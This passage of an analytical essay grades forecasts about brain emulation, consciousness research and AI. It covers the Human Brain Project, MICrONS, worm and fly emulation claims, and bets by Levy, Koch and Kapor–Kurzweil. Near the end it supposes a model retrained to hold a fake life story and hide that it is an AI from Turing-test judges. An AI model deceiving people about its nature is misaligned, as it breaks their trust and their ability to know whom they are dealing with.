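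Horgan's argument works better against reverse-engineering than against emulation. Engineers might be able to copy a brain without deciphering its codes, but they would have to know which details to copy, and he is probably right that nobody knew this in 2010. He allowed that the prophecies might come true "someday", so he set no deadline either. Only his claim that artificial brains were not imminent has been tested, and it has held up.

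### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes. The project received €607 million instead of the promised €1 billion, and only €406 million of that came from the EU, according to a 2023 *Nature* feature that Scientific American republished as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

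The Human Brain Project aimed to develop tools and infrastructure for studying the brain and its diseases. Markram also claimed publicly that it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain, down to its cells, within a decade. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives the goal as a simulation of the entire brain by 2023. Many neuroscientists never believed the claim. Peter Dayan of University College London told the *Guardian* in July 2014 that building the capacity for a larger simulation was "radically premature".

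By then scientists were in open conflict over the project. Markram and the other two members of its executive committee had cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter asking the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose, and *The Scientist* reported that more than 250 were threatening a boycott. The signatories complained of bad management as well as bad science, so the letter was more than a forecast that the simulation would fail. Markram thought some of them were unwilling to unite behind a single vision.

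An independent committee told the project to state its scientific goals more clearly and to bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. By June, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the project was turning into an information hub that would supply neuroscientists with computing tools and models. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* says more bluntly that the project effectively rebranded itself as a software project. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, replied that research infrastructure had been part of the proposal from the outset. The original aims did include it, but judging the project by infrastructure alone leaves out the aim that made it famous.

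In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an independent panel working for the European Commission judged the project against its specific objective of building a computing infrastructure for neuroscience (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). By that standard it did well. Its platform, EBRAINS, offered more than 1,000 datasets and 160 compatible tools. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. These are real achievements, but heavy use of EBRAINS doesn't show that anyone understands the brain better.

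The *Nature* feature describes more mixed results. Project scientists mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and identified six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. They also built a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, about 0.006% of the number in a human brain. A trial with 356 patients was testing whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. But Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one.

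### A cubic millimetre of mouse

IARPA's MICrONS programme (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) had a much smaller target. It started in 2016 and was to run for five years and cost about $100 million. Researchers were to record the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex and then map the connections between them. That volume is about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain and a millionth of a human one.

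IARPA funded three teams. One team, from Baylor College of Medicine, Princeton University and the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Paul Allen had founded in 2003, produced the well-known map. Baylor scientists recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes, and the Princeton group used AI to trace the cells from one slice to the next. The team released the data in 2021 and published the main papers in *Nature* in April 2025. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections.

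Outsiders can download the map to confirm that it exists and check its size, but its quality is harder to judge. Software traced most of the cells, and by 2025 people had corrected only a small fraction of the long fibres, so a grader who required an error-free wiring diagram would mark the target as unmet. IARPA's wording allowed graders to be lenient about these errors, but not about the volume or the recordings.

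The map is also evidence against the scepticism of Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In 1979 he said it was useless to ask for such things as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS team did not fully achieve this, because it did not record every neuron or get every connection right. But Crick chose the example because it seemed impossible, and scientists came close within 46 years.

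IARPA also had a more ambitious goal for MICrONS, which was to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them to transform machine learning. The team found, for example, that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, and it built a model that predicts how the recorded neurons respond to new videos. These results are useful for neuroscience, but they have had no obvious influence on today's leading AI systems. IARPA's critics and supporters could argue for years about what would count as a transformation.

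| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: scientists understand the brain's basic principles | About 2030 | No agreed test | Open |
| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Whether it can talk to an audience | Missed |
| Human Brain Project: research infrastructure | 2023 | Datasets, tools and users | Delivered |
| MICrONS: a map of a cubic millimetre of cortex | About 2021 | The released data | Delivered, with errors still to correct |
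| MICrONS: machine learning transformed by brain algorithms | About 2021 | No agreed test | No clear success |

Defenders of big brain projects think this kind of grading is the wrong way to judge them. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, told *Nature* that big science doesn't always have to be about moonshots when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. He defended gathering data and thought EBRAINS was a valuable tool. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the Human Brain Project, doubted that the project would have been funded at all "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

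O'Leary may well be right about the funding, but that is a reason to distrust the dates in grant proposals. If funders reward the boldest promise, scientists who give honest estimates lose out to those who don't. Even if the tools are valuable, that doesn't show the promise was needed. To show that the ambition was worthwhile, its defenders would have to compare the project with what the same scientists could have done with €607 million of ordinary grants, and no one made that comparison. The promise also had drawbacks. Jorge Mejias, who joined in 2019, said that scepticism from the early quarrels had lingered.

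## Small animals as test cases for brain emulation

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, far fewer than the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped. Biologists published a map of the worm's neurons and their connections in 1986, but forty years later nobody has copied it in software. A forecast about the worm can be proved wrong decades before a forecast about the human brain comes due.

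### Why a worm

Every worm has the same neurons in the same pattern, so biologists have named each one. The animals are transparent, almost genetically identical and easy to modify. In 2002 the computer scientist David Harel proposed a complete model of the worm as a grand challenge for computing, according to the timeline kept by OpenWorm, an open-source project that later set out to build one.

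Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divides brain emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, slicing it and imaging the slices finely enough to see the connections. Participants at the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap generally agreed that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Interpretation means using software to turn the images into a model, which requires tracing each cell, finding its synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal each other), identifying its type and estimating how it responds to signals. Simulation means running the model on a computer, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

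Biologists had largely finished scanning the worm's nervous system by 1986, and an ordinary computer can run simple models of its 302 neurons. Most of the remaining difficulty is in interpreting the scans, which faster chips don't solve.

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their proposal to be testable, so they borrowed the idea of "falsifiable design" from the writer Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its uncertainties and the experiments that would reduce them. Their most important assumption was that the brain has what they called scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, a model can replace everything smaller with a summary, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Researchers can look for such a level in a worm with relatively little effort.

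The first milestone in the roadmap is a simulation of a generic organism, which is not counted as an emulation because it would copy no particular animal. The next milestones are emulations of a worm or similar creature, a snail or insect that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a human. According to the roadmap, the worm may not be the best place to start, because its neurons are so small that biologists had few electrical recordings from them. The roadmap suggested snails and fruit flies as promising alternatives.

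### A forecast of 99.8%

In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, looked for nematode simulations and found a series of abandoned projects. In the late 1990s, a team at the University of Oregon planned to model every neuron and synapse, but Kaufman found no paper on it. Another group released an initial report in 1998 and apparently went no further. Around 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University simulated a worm that backed away from a poke on the head. They didn't know how strong the real connections between neurons were, so they used a learning algorithm to find strengths that produced the right movement. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, the simulated worm didn't do much else.

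Kaufman had first posted his review on the forum LessWrong, where David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT, replied that he was working on the problem. Dalrymple thought the existing map was of little help. He planned to use light to switch individual neurons on and off in living worms, record how the others responded, and repeat this thousands of times while software chose the next experiment. He expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still unsolved in 2020. He warned readers that he was "a disciple of Kurzweil" and prone to predicting ridiculously early dates.

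Another reader asked for a version that he could register on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that it would exist on 1 January 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a follow-up post by another LessWrong user, says that nobody registered these forecasts. But the 2011 discussion links to both entries, and a later comment reports that both were judged "wrong".

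| Deadline | Stated chance | Brier score | Log penalty | Odds implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2014 | 76% | 0.58 | 2.1 bits | About 3 to 1 |
| 1 January 2020 | 99.8% | 0.996 | 9.0 bits | 499 to 1 |

The log penalty here is the earlier log score in base 2 with the sign reversed. One bit is the penalty for giving 50% to something that happened, so a 9.0-bit outcome is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads nine times in a row. The two penalties should not be added, because the 2020 forecast could hardly fail unless the 2014 one had failed too. Together the forecasts gave a 0.2% chance to what happened, so the total penalty is 9.0 bits, not 11. They also imply that after missing the 2014 deadline, Dalrymple should still have been about 99.2% sure of success by 2020.

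Someone who believes a 99.8% forecast should be willing to risk $499 to win $1. One reader asked to bet with Dalrymple at those odds, and the discussion shows no sign that he accepted. A $10 stake would have won the reader $4,990 if Dalrymple failed. Even someone who put the chance of failure at only 1% could expect to gain about $4 for every dollar staked.

Dalrymple split the remaining 0.2% into 0.04% for an event that would disrupt neuroscience, up to and including the collapse of civilisation, and 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it would take eight years. A reader objected that many people on the forum would put the chance of civilisation being disrupted in that time above 0.2%, even before considering more ordinary setbacks. The reader suspected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Dalrymple agreed, but replied that "being aware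 of the planning fallacy does not make it go away".

The reader then suggested taking 10 to 15 percentage points off any forecast about technology. This is a crude rule, but subtracting 15 points would have cut the penalty for the 2020 forecast from 9.0 bits to 2.7. A different reader gave a 90% chance that there would be no emulation of the worm by 2015, for a Brier score of 0.01. That reader argued that PhD students in general are wildly optimistic in their first years and usually graduate with something far from their original goal.

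Nobody settled what counted as a "complete" simulation. The reader who had asked for the numbers also asked how a judge would recognise a complete or functional simulation. Dalrymple answered that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology contests, takes months to write such rules, and that his own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him. The lack of a definition turned out not to matter much, because no simulation came close to being complete. Stephen Larson, who coordinated OpenWorm, told CNN in 2015 that his project was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal.

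In late 2014 the website Science Alert reported that an international team had uploaded the worm. Kaufman explained in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that people working on OpenWorm had actually built a robot based on the worm's wiring, apparently with every connection set to either +1 or −1. A generous judge who accepted the headline could still have marked Dalrymple's 2020 forecast as correct.

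Dalrymple left the project in 2012. He later wrote that with $1 million of initial funding he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did. That may well be true, but his forecast wasn't conditional on funding, and the 0.2% was supposed to cover ordinary setbacks such as losing it.

Kaufman missed as well. He wrote in 2011 that a nematode would probably be simulated in about ten years, and has since acknowledged that progress fell far short of that schedule. He gave no probability, so his forecast can't be scored in the same way. He also used the worm to estimate how long human emulation would take. If the worm took 25 years and a human needed 100 times as much discovery, the human would take 2,500 years, or 250 if success with the worm made progress ten times faster. In the original forum version of his review, he wrote "probably hundreds of years". Both multipliers are guesses, as he more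 or less admitted, so the calculation isn't much use as a forecast.

A reader of the 2021 post had a better objection to this kind of reasoning. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to land a rocket on its tail by 1980 and failed, it would have been a mistake to conclude that the landing was centuries away. Engineers did it in 1993. The worm projects were also small, so their failure is fairly weak evidence about what a large, well-funded project could do, though it is strong evidence against a forecast that gave a 99.8% chance of success by 2020.

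### What the wiring map leaves out

In the simplest model of a neuron, each input has a weight, and the neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. Like other connectomes, the 1986 map gives neither the weights nor the thresholds.

Not knowing even the signs of the connections is a serious gap, because if 20 connections in a circuit could each be positive or negative, more than a million different circuits fit the same diagram. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman that biologists didn't know the signs of many of the worm's synapses. He passed on advice from David Hall, one of the scientists behind the worm data, not to spend time simulating the animal until there were better measurements. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might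 be easier to emulate despite its size.

Larson disagreed. He pointed out that nobody had a connectome of the retina, and that a simulation could use a placeholder for each missing sign until someone measured it. Building the simulation first would also help experimenters see which measurements to make. That is a reasonable way to organise research, but it doesn't help estimate how long the measurements will take, and the forecasts depended on that.

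Weights and thresholds may also be the wrong way to describe a worm's nervous system. Its neurons seem to rely less on all-or-nothing spikes than those of most animals, and more on gradual changes in voltage. A synapse's effect varies with its recent activity and the chemicals around it, so a single number may not capture it. Chemicals can also carry signals between neurons that share no synapse, and wiring diagrams don't show these routes.

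Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton has since measured some of what was missing. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded. An early report covered 10,438 pairs of neurons. The measured influences differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because some signals bypass synapses. This is close to the experiment Dalrymple had proposed, and it supports his view that the wiring map was not enough, although he misjudged how long the work would take.

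A model that combines measurements from many worms may match their average and still not work. For example, one worm's circuit may work because connection A is strong and B is weak, and another's because A is weak and B is strong, but a circuit with both at medium strength may fail. An emulator therefore needs many measurements from the same animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, data that match structure to activity in a single individual are exceptionally rare.

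Worms can also learn to seek out a temperature at which they have found food. They don't grow new neurons or connections to do this, so Kaufman inferred that they must change the strength of existing connections. All the simulations he knew of in 2014 kept those strengths fixed and so could not learn. Nor had anyone measured the strengths in a particular worm, so the simulations could not be copies of any individual.

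### Better worms, and a map of the fly

Researchers have made progress on the worm since the 2021 post reported none. By 2023 they could record activity across most of its brain while it moved, using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. By then they also had models that partly predicted its behaviour from the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring, with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. They also warn that recording neurons without disturbing them is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, since many settings can produce the same activity. Like Dalrymple, they want experimenters to disturb neurons and observe the effects.

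Mapping has advanced faster than this kind of measurement. They estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They expect that researchers will be able to map ever larger brains but not record most of the neurons in them. They propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish and flies to find out which details matter before anyone pays for the same work in a mouse.

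The fruit fly has become the other main test case. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model the whole brain with very simple neurons, which work like the weight-and-threshold neurons above except that inputs build up over time and gradually leak away. The weight of each connection depends on its number of synapses, which is still only a stand-in for measured strength. Its sign comes from software that infers from microscope images which chemical a neuron releases. In 2011 Hayworth expected researchers to learn to recognise such signs in more brain systems, and they have made much progress towards this in the fly.

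Shiu's team stimulated this model's sugar- and water-sensing neurons, and according to a passage quoted by Futurism, the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are required for a real fly to start feeding. A separate model of the fly's visual system, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, matched recordings from dozens of experiments. These are good results for models that leave out so much, and they count against the strongest version of Dalrymple's complaint about connectomes. But both concern particular circuits, and Shiu's model has no learning, hormones or hunger.

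### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg announced that his company, Eon Systems, a start-up that plans to emulate a mouse, had uploaded a fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) he called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating. Andregg didn't explain what the 91% measured. According to TechYes, Eon had released no scientific paper or independent verification with the videos.

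Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the method and made much more modest claims. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body that other researchers had built. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and passes the result to controllers that move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

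A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon used only a handful. The team set by hand how strongly each one affected movements such as turning. The visual system's activity looks impressive in the video, but Eon called it "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did. Eon also wrote that the results did not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

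The video is weak evidence mainly because the body already had controllers trained to imitate a walking fly. The brain model in effect sent it commands such as "go forward" or "turn left". In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) replaced the connectome. I think this is right about the video, but not about Shiu's model, which had passed separate tests before Eon connected it to a body.

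A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington soon made a similar point in an experiment described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a simulated *C. elegans* nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, although a worm's nervous system contains no instructions for using legs. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller with the wiring of a real fly's brain and got stable movement on a range of tasks. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies' movements. A virtual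 fly can therefore walk with a fly's wiring, a worm's wiring or an ordinary trained network, so its walking is not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand, so its method differed from Brunton's, but the same control experiment would help in both cases. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If it could, the real wiring would have made no visible difference. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

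Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the 2024 brain model, partly agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. There may be, but if using a connectome is enough to reach the lowest level, Shiu's model had already reached it in 2024 and Eon had no new upload to announce.

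*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) supplies one of the missing parts, a map that covers a fly's brain and nerve cord together. A future model could use it to trace commands from the brain through the neurons that control the legs, and so rely less on pre-trained controllers.

### Train it, copy it, test the copy

Kaufman proposed a much harder test in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. An experimenter trains two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scans and simulates each worm. If the simulated worms respond as their originals had learned to, that would be good progress, but Kaufman also wanted to see them learn something new. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a simpler version in 2008: checking whether an emulated snail or insect kept the responses its original had learned.

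Using two groups prevents a generic model from passing. A simulation with typical worm behaviour but no individual memories would respond the same way every time, so it would be right about only one group. If the experimenter assigns each of ten worms to a group by coin toss and doesn't tell the modellers the results, they have a one in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. They trained worms to react to a smell, froze and revived them, and found that the worms still remembered it. This suggests that the memory survives in the worm's physical structure when its neurons stop signalling, which matters because scanning at this resolution kills the animal. Nobody yet knows how to find that memory in a scan.

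| Test | Has a model passed? | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| The animal moves in a lifelike way | Yes, even with a worm's wiring in a fly's body | The movement software works |
| It responds correctly to a stimulus | Yes, for example the 2004 worm that backed away from a poke | Some set of connection strengths produces the response |
| It predicts the activity of real neurons | Partly, for some circuits in the fly | The model captures something about how those circuits work |
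| It keeps what one animal learned | No known case | The scan and the model preserve at least one memory |

Kaufman's test is stricter than Dalrymple's forecast, which was for a simulation of the worm's nervous system and didn't mention any individual worm's memories. A model that behaved like a typical worm in every respect, including the ability to learn, could reasonably have counted as "complete" without reproducing what a particular worm knew. It would be unfair to mark Dalrymple wrong over individual memories, but nobody had built a model of even a typical worm by 2020. Eon's Andregg says the company's fly can't form long-term memories, so it fails at least half of Kaufman's test.

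Modellers could also pass Kaufman's test without emulating a worm. If biologists discovered that one synapse stores the learned response, modellers could measure that synapse, copy its strength into a generic simulation and ignore everything else about the animal. Testing several kinds of memory, without telling the modellers in advance which ones, would make this harder. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, calls for the field to agree on success criteria and ways of validating them. Eon says it is drafting a framework for grading emulations and uploads, but somebody else should choose the tests because Eon will want its own flies and mice to do well.

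## Wagers that run for decades

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years, a result anyone could judge.

### Levy and the chess programs

At an AI meeting in Edinburgh, Levy beat John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, in a friendly game of chess. McCarthy then told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within a decade. Levy bet McCarthy £250 that no program would win a match against him by the end of August 1978. He made the same bet with Donald Michie, who surveyed his colleagues about human-level AI a few years later. Seymour Papert of MIT and the computer scientist Ed Kozdrowicki later joined McCarthy's side, and the total grew to £1,250. The bets were at even odds, and nobody adjusted the stakes for inflation, although British prices roughly tripled before the deadline.

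For most of the decade Levy saw no point in playing a formal match, because the programs were too weak. In 1977 and 1978 he beat Chess 4.5, the Soviet program Kaissa and a version of Mac Hack, the program that had beaten Hubert Dreyfus. As the deadline arrived, he played the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, in Toronto. He lost one game and drew another, but won the match. He would have lost the bet if its terms had required a program to win only one game.

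Levy knew what the programs did badly, so he steered towards quiet positions, where there was little to calculate, and waited for his opponent to weaken its own position. In the game he lost, he tried a sharp and dubious opening instead. His victory showed that a strong player who prepared for the best program could still beat it, though an equally strong player without that preparation might not have done so well.

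The result also gave little idea of how close the programs were to Levy's level, since he would have won the same money against a much weaker opponent. He said afterwards that Chess 4.7 was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. The ratings that Russell and Norvig later plotted are more informative because they show the gap closing year by year.

In 1976 Levy also wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right, as he beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 and Deep Thought did not beat him until 1989, also by 4–0. But in the same passage he speculated that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 21 years later. McCarthy had bet that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and it took about 21. That is a large error, but arguably a smaller one than Levy's.

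### A case of wine on consciousness

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness. He meant a specific kind of brain activity that goes with conscious experience, perhaps in a small set of neurons with special properties. They made the bet after a day at a consciousness conference in Bremen, without naming a judge or defining "clear". The terms survived partly because a Swedish journalist, Per Snaprud, wrote about them.

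Chalmers is best known for what he calls the hard problem, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. The bet was about the easier question of which brain activity comes with experience. Koch could therefore have won without solving the hard problem or requiring Chalmers to change his philosophy.

By 2023 the best evidence came from a set of experiments that tested two leading theories against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the relevant activity mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on its predictions, and other researchers, working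 as the Cogitate Consortium, ran the tests.

The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while the picture was visible. The researchers found activity there that lasted as long as the picture, but the synchronisation did not last. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing.

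The consortium presented its first results in New York in June 2023, at the annual meeting of the society that had met in Bremen. Koch conceded on stage and gave Chalmers the wine. He could have contested the bet, because he favoured integrated information theory, which arguably did slightly better. But a few months later more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling that theory pseudoscience, so he would have struggled to convince others that the matter was clear.

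Even if one theory had passed every test, Koch might still have lost the bet. The experiments compared large-scale patterns of activity, whereas he had originally hoped for something as specific as a type of neuron. A theory that passes three tests can also still fail a fourth. The outcome counts against Koch's schedule, and mildly against anyone else who expected neuroscientists to explain the mind by the 2020s, but it is hardly evidence that they never will.

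Koch offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted, saying he hoped to lose. The new bet ends in 2048, when Koch will be 91. The loose wording did no harm in 2023 because both men agreed that nobody had found a signature. It could matter a lot in 2048 if scientists have a good candidate that half the field rejects.

### Kapor, Kurzweil and the Turing test

Levy and Koch had to arrange their own bets. In 2002 the Long Now Foundation opened Long Bets, a website where people can register a prediction, find an opponent and leave the stakes with the foundation. The winner's share goes to charity. According to Centauri Dreams, if the winner dies before the bet is settled, the foundation picks the charity closest to that person's original intentions.

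The first bet on the site is between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and each man put up $10,000. The $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor argued in *Bet 1* (2002) that people learn mostly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, senses and feelings never gets written down. He expected a computer that had learned from books to lack this knowledge, and a smart judge to expose the gap by asking about it. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, a college entrance exam, but thought it impossible to foresee when, or even if, one would fool such a judge. Kurzweil replied on the same page that computers would match the brain's processing power before 2020 and that scientists would supply the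 software by reverse-engineering the brain "well within thirty years".

Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three humans by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. All four candidates may invent personal histories. Each judge then marks every candidate as human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

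The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges mark it as human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three humans. Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, for a median of 3. If the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 2, the computer meets the second condition because its median is higher than two of theirs.

A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. That number matters more than one might expect, because even a perfect imitation of a human would often fail. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart at all, so each ranks the four at random and marks only the bottom one as a machine. The three judges can give the computer 64 equally likely combinations of ranks:

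- In 32 of these, its median is 3 or 4. It then always passes, because at most one human can have a higher median.
- In 10, its median is 1, and it always fails.
- In the other 22, its median is 2, and it passes only if the humans' ranks fall in a favourable way, which happens 2 times in 11.

Its chance of passing one trial is therefore (32 + 4)/64, or about 56%. Over a session of three independent trials, the missing rule makes a large difference:

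| Trials the computer must pass | Chance for a perfect imitation |
|---|---|
| All three | 18% |
| At least two | 59% |
| At least one | 92% |

A committee of three will choose the number of trials in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Each man takes a seat or appoints someone to it, and those two members pick the third. If they can't agree, the foundation picks someone to represent a "middle ground". The committee also chooses the judges and the human candidates, writes everyone's instructions, and decides how to resolve its own deadlocks. It would be better to fix the number of trials now, because by 2029 each side may have a good idea which number would make it win.

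Repeated attempts favour Kurzweil because he needs only one success. He can call a session before 2029 if he pays for it. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one, which still allows three in total. If a perfect imitation had to pass two trials out of three, its chance of succeeding in at least one of three sessions would be about 93%.

Some of the definitions now seem odd. A "Human" must be someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, not even an external computer. Read literally, that might exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work, but the committee will presumably read it as barring judges and human candidates from such help during the test. A "Computer" can't contain biological neurons but can contain artificial emulations of them, so a whole brain emulation could win the bet for Kurzweil.

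### The five-minute test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported five-minute tests in which each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5, which was playing a character, 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the people it competed with. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026.

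| | Kapor–Kurzweil trial | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes, shared between two |
| Candidates | One computer and three humans | One computer and one human |
| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee | Students and paid online volunteers |
| What the computer must do | Fool two judges and match two humans in median rank | Be chosen at least as often as the human |

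If judges split their time evenly, they spent two and a half minutes on each partner. The bet's two-hour interviews are 48 times as long. A long interview can expose faults that a short one would usually miss. If a system makes a revealing slip in 5% of five-minute chats, the chance of at least one slip in two hours, or 24 such periods, is 71%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* mentions that the researchers also ran a version with 15-minute chats, still only an eighth as long as one of the bet's interviews.

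The judges also differed from the "smart judge" Kapor had in mind. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online volunteers, possibly because they could ask about local details and shared experiences. A judge who had studied language models for years would know many more ways to detect one, as Levy knew what chess programs did badly.

Kurzweil argued in 2002 that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed Turing test. The short version is not designed well enough to rule out such tricks. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, scored 23%, while GPT-4o scored 21%. GPT-4o is far more capable, so the test was measuring something other than capability. Bergen said that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

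AI companies usually train their models to say that they are AI, which seems like a serious handicap in a test of impersonation. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both played a character for five minutes when told to, but without one, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The training may explain some of the drop, because the instructions without a character didn't tell the models to pretend to be a particular person. A stricter model might refuse to play a character, or play one for an hour and then admit to being an AI when a judge asked sincerely.

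But this training probably won't decide the bet, because whoever calls a session can choose or provide the computer. Kurzweil could use a model like LLaMa, which its developer lets people download and retrain. He would need to train it to keep one life story consistent for two hours and to hide how much it knows and how fast it can write. The committee writes the computer's instructions, but if it refused to supply a character, he could build one into the model beforehand. If a model failed only because it was honest, we would learn almost nothing about its intelligence.

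None of this has settled the bet. Under the rules, only a session run by the committee counts, and none appears to have taken place. Kurzweil has reasons to wait for the final session in 2029. The rules require him to fund any earlier session but not that one, and AI systems will probably be better by then. So the lack of a session is no sign that he expects to lose.

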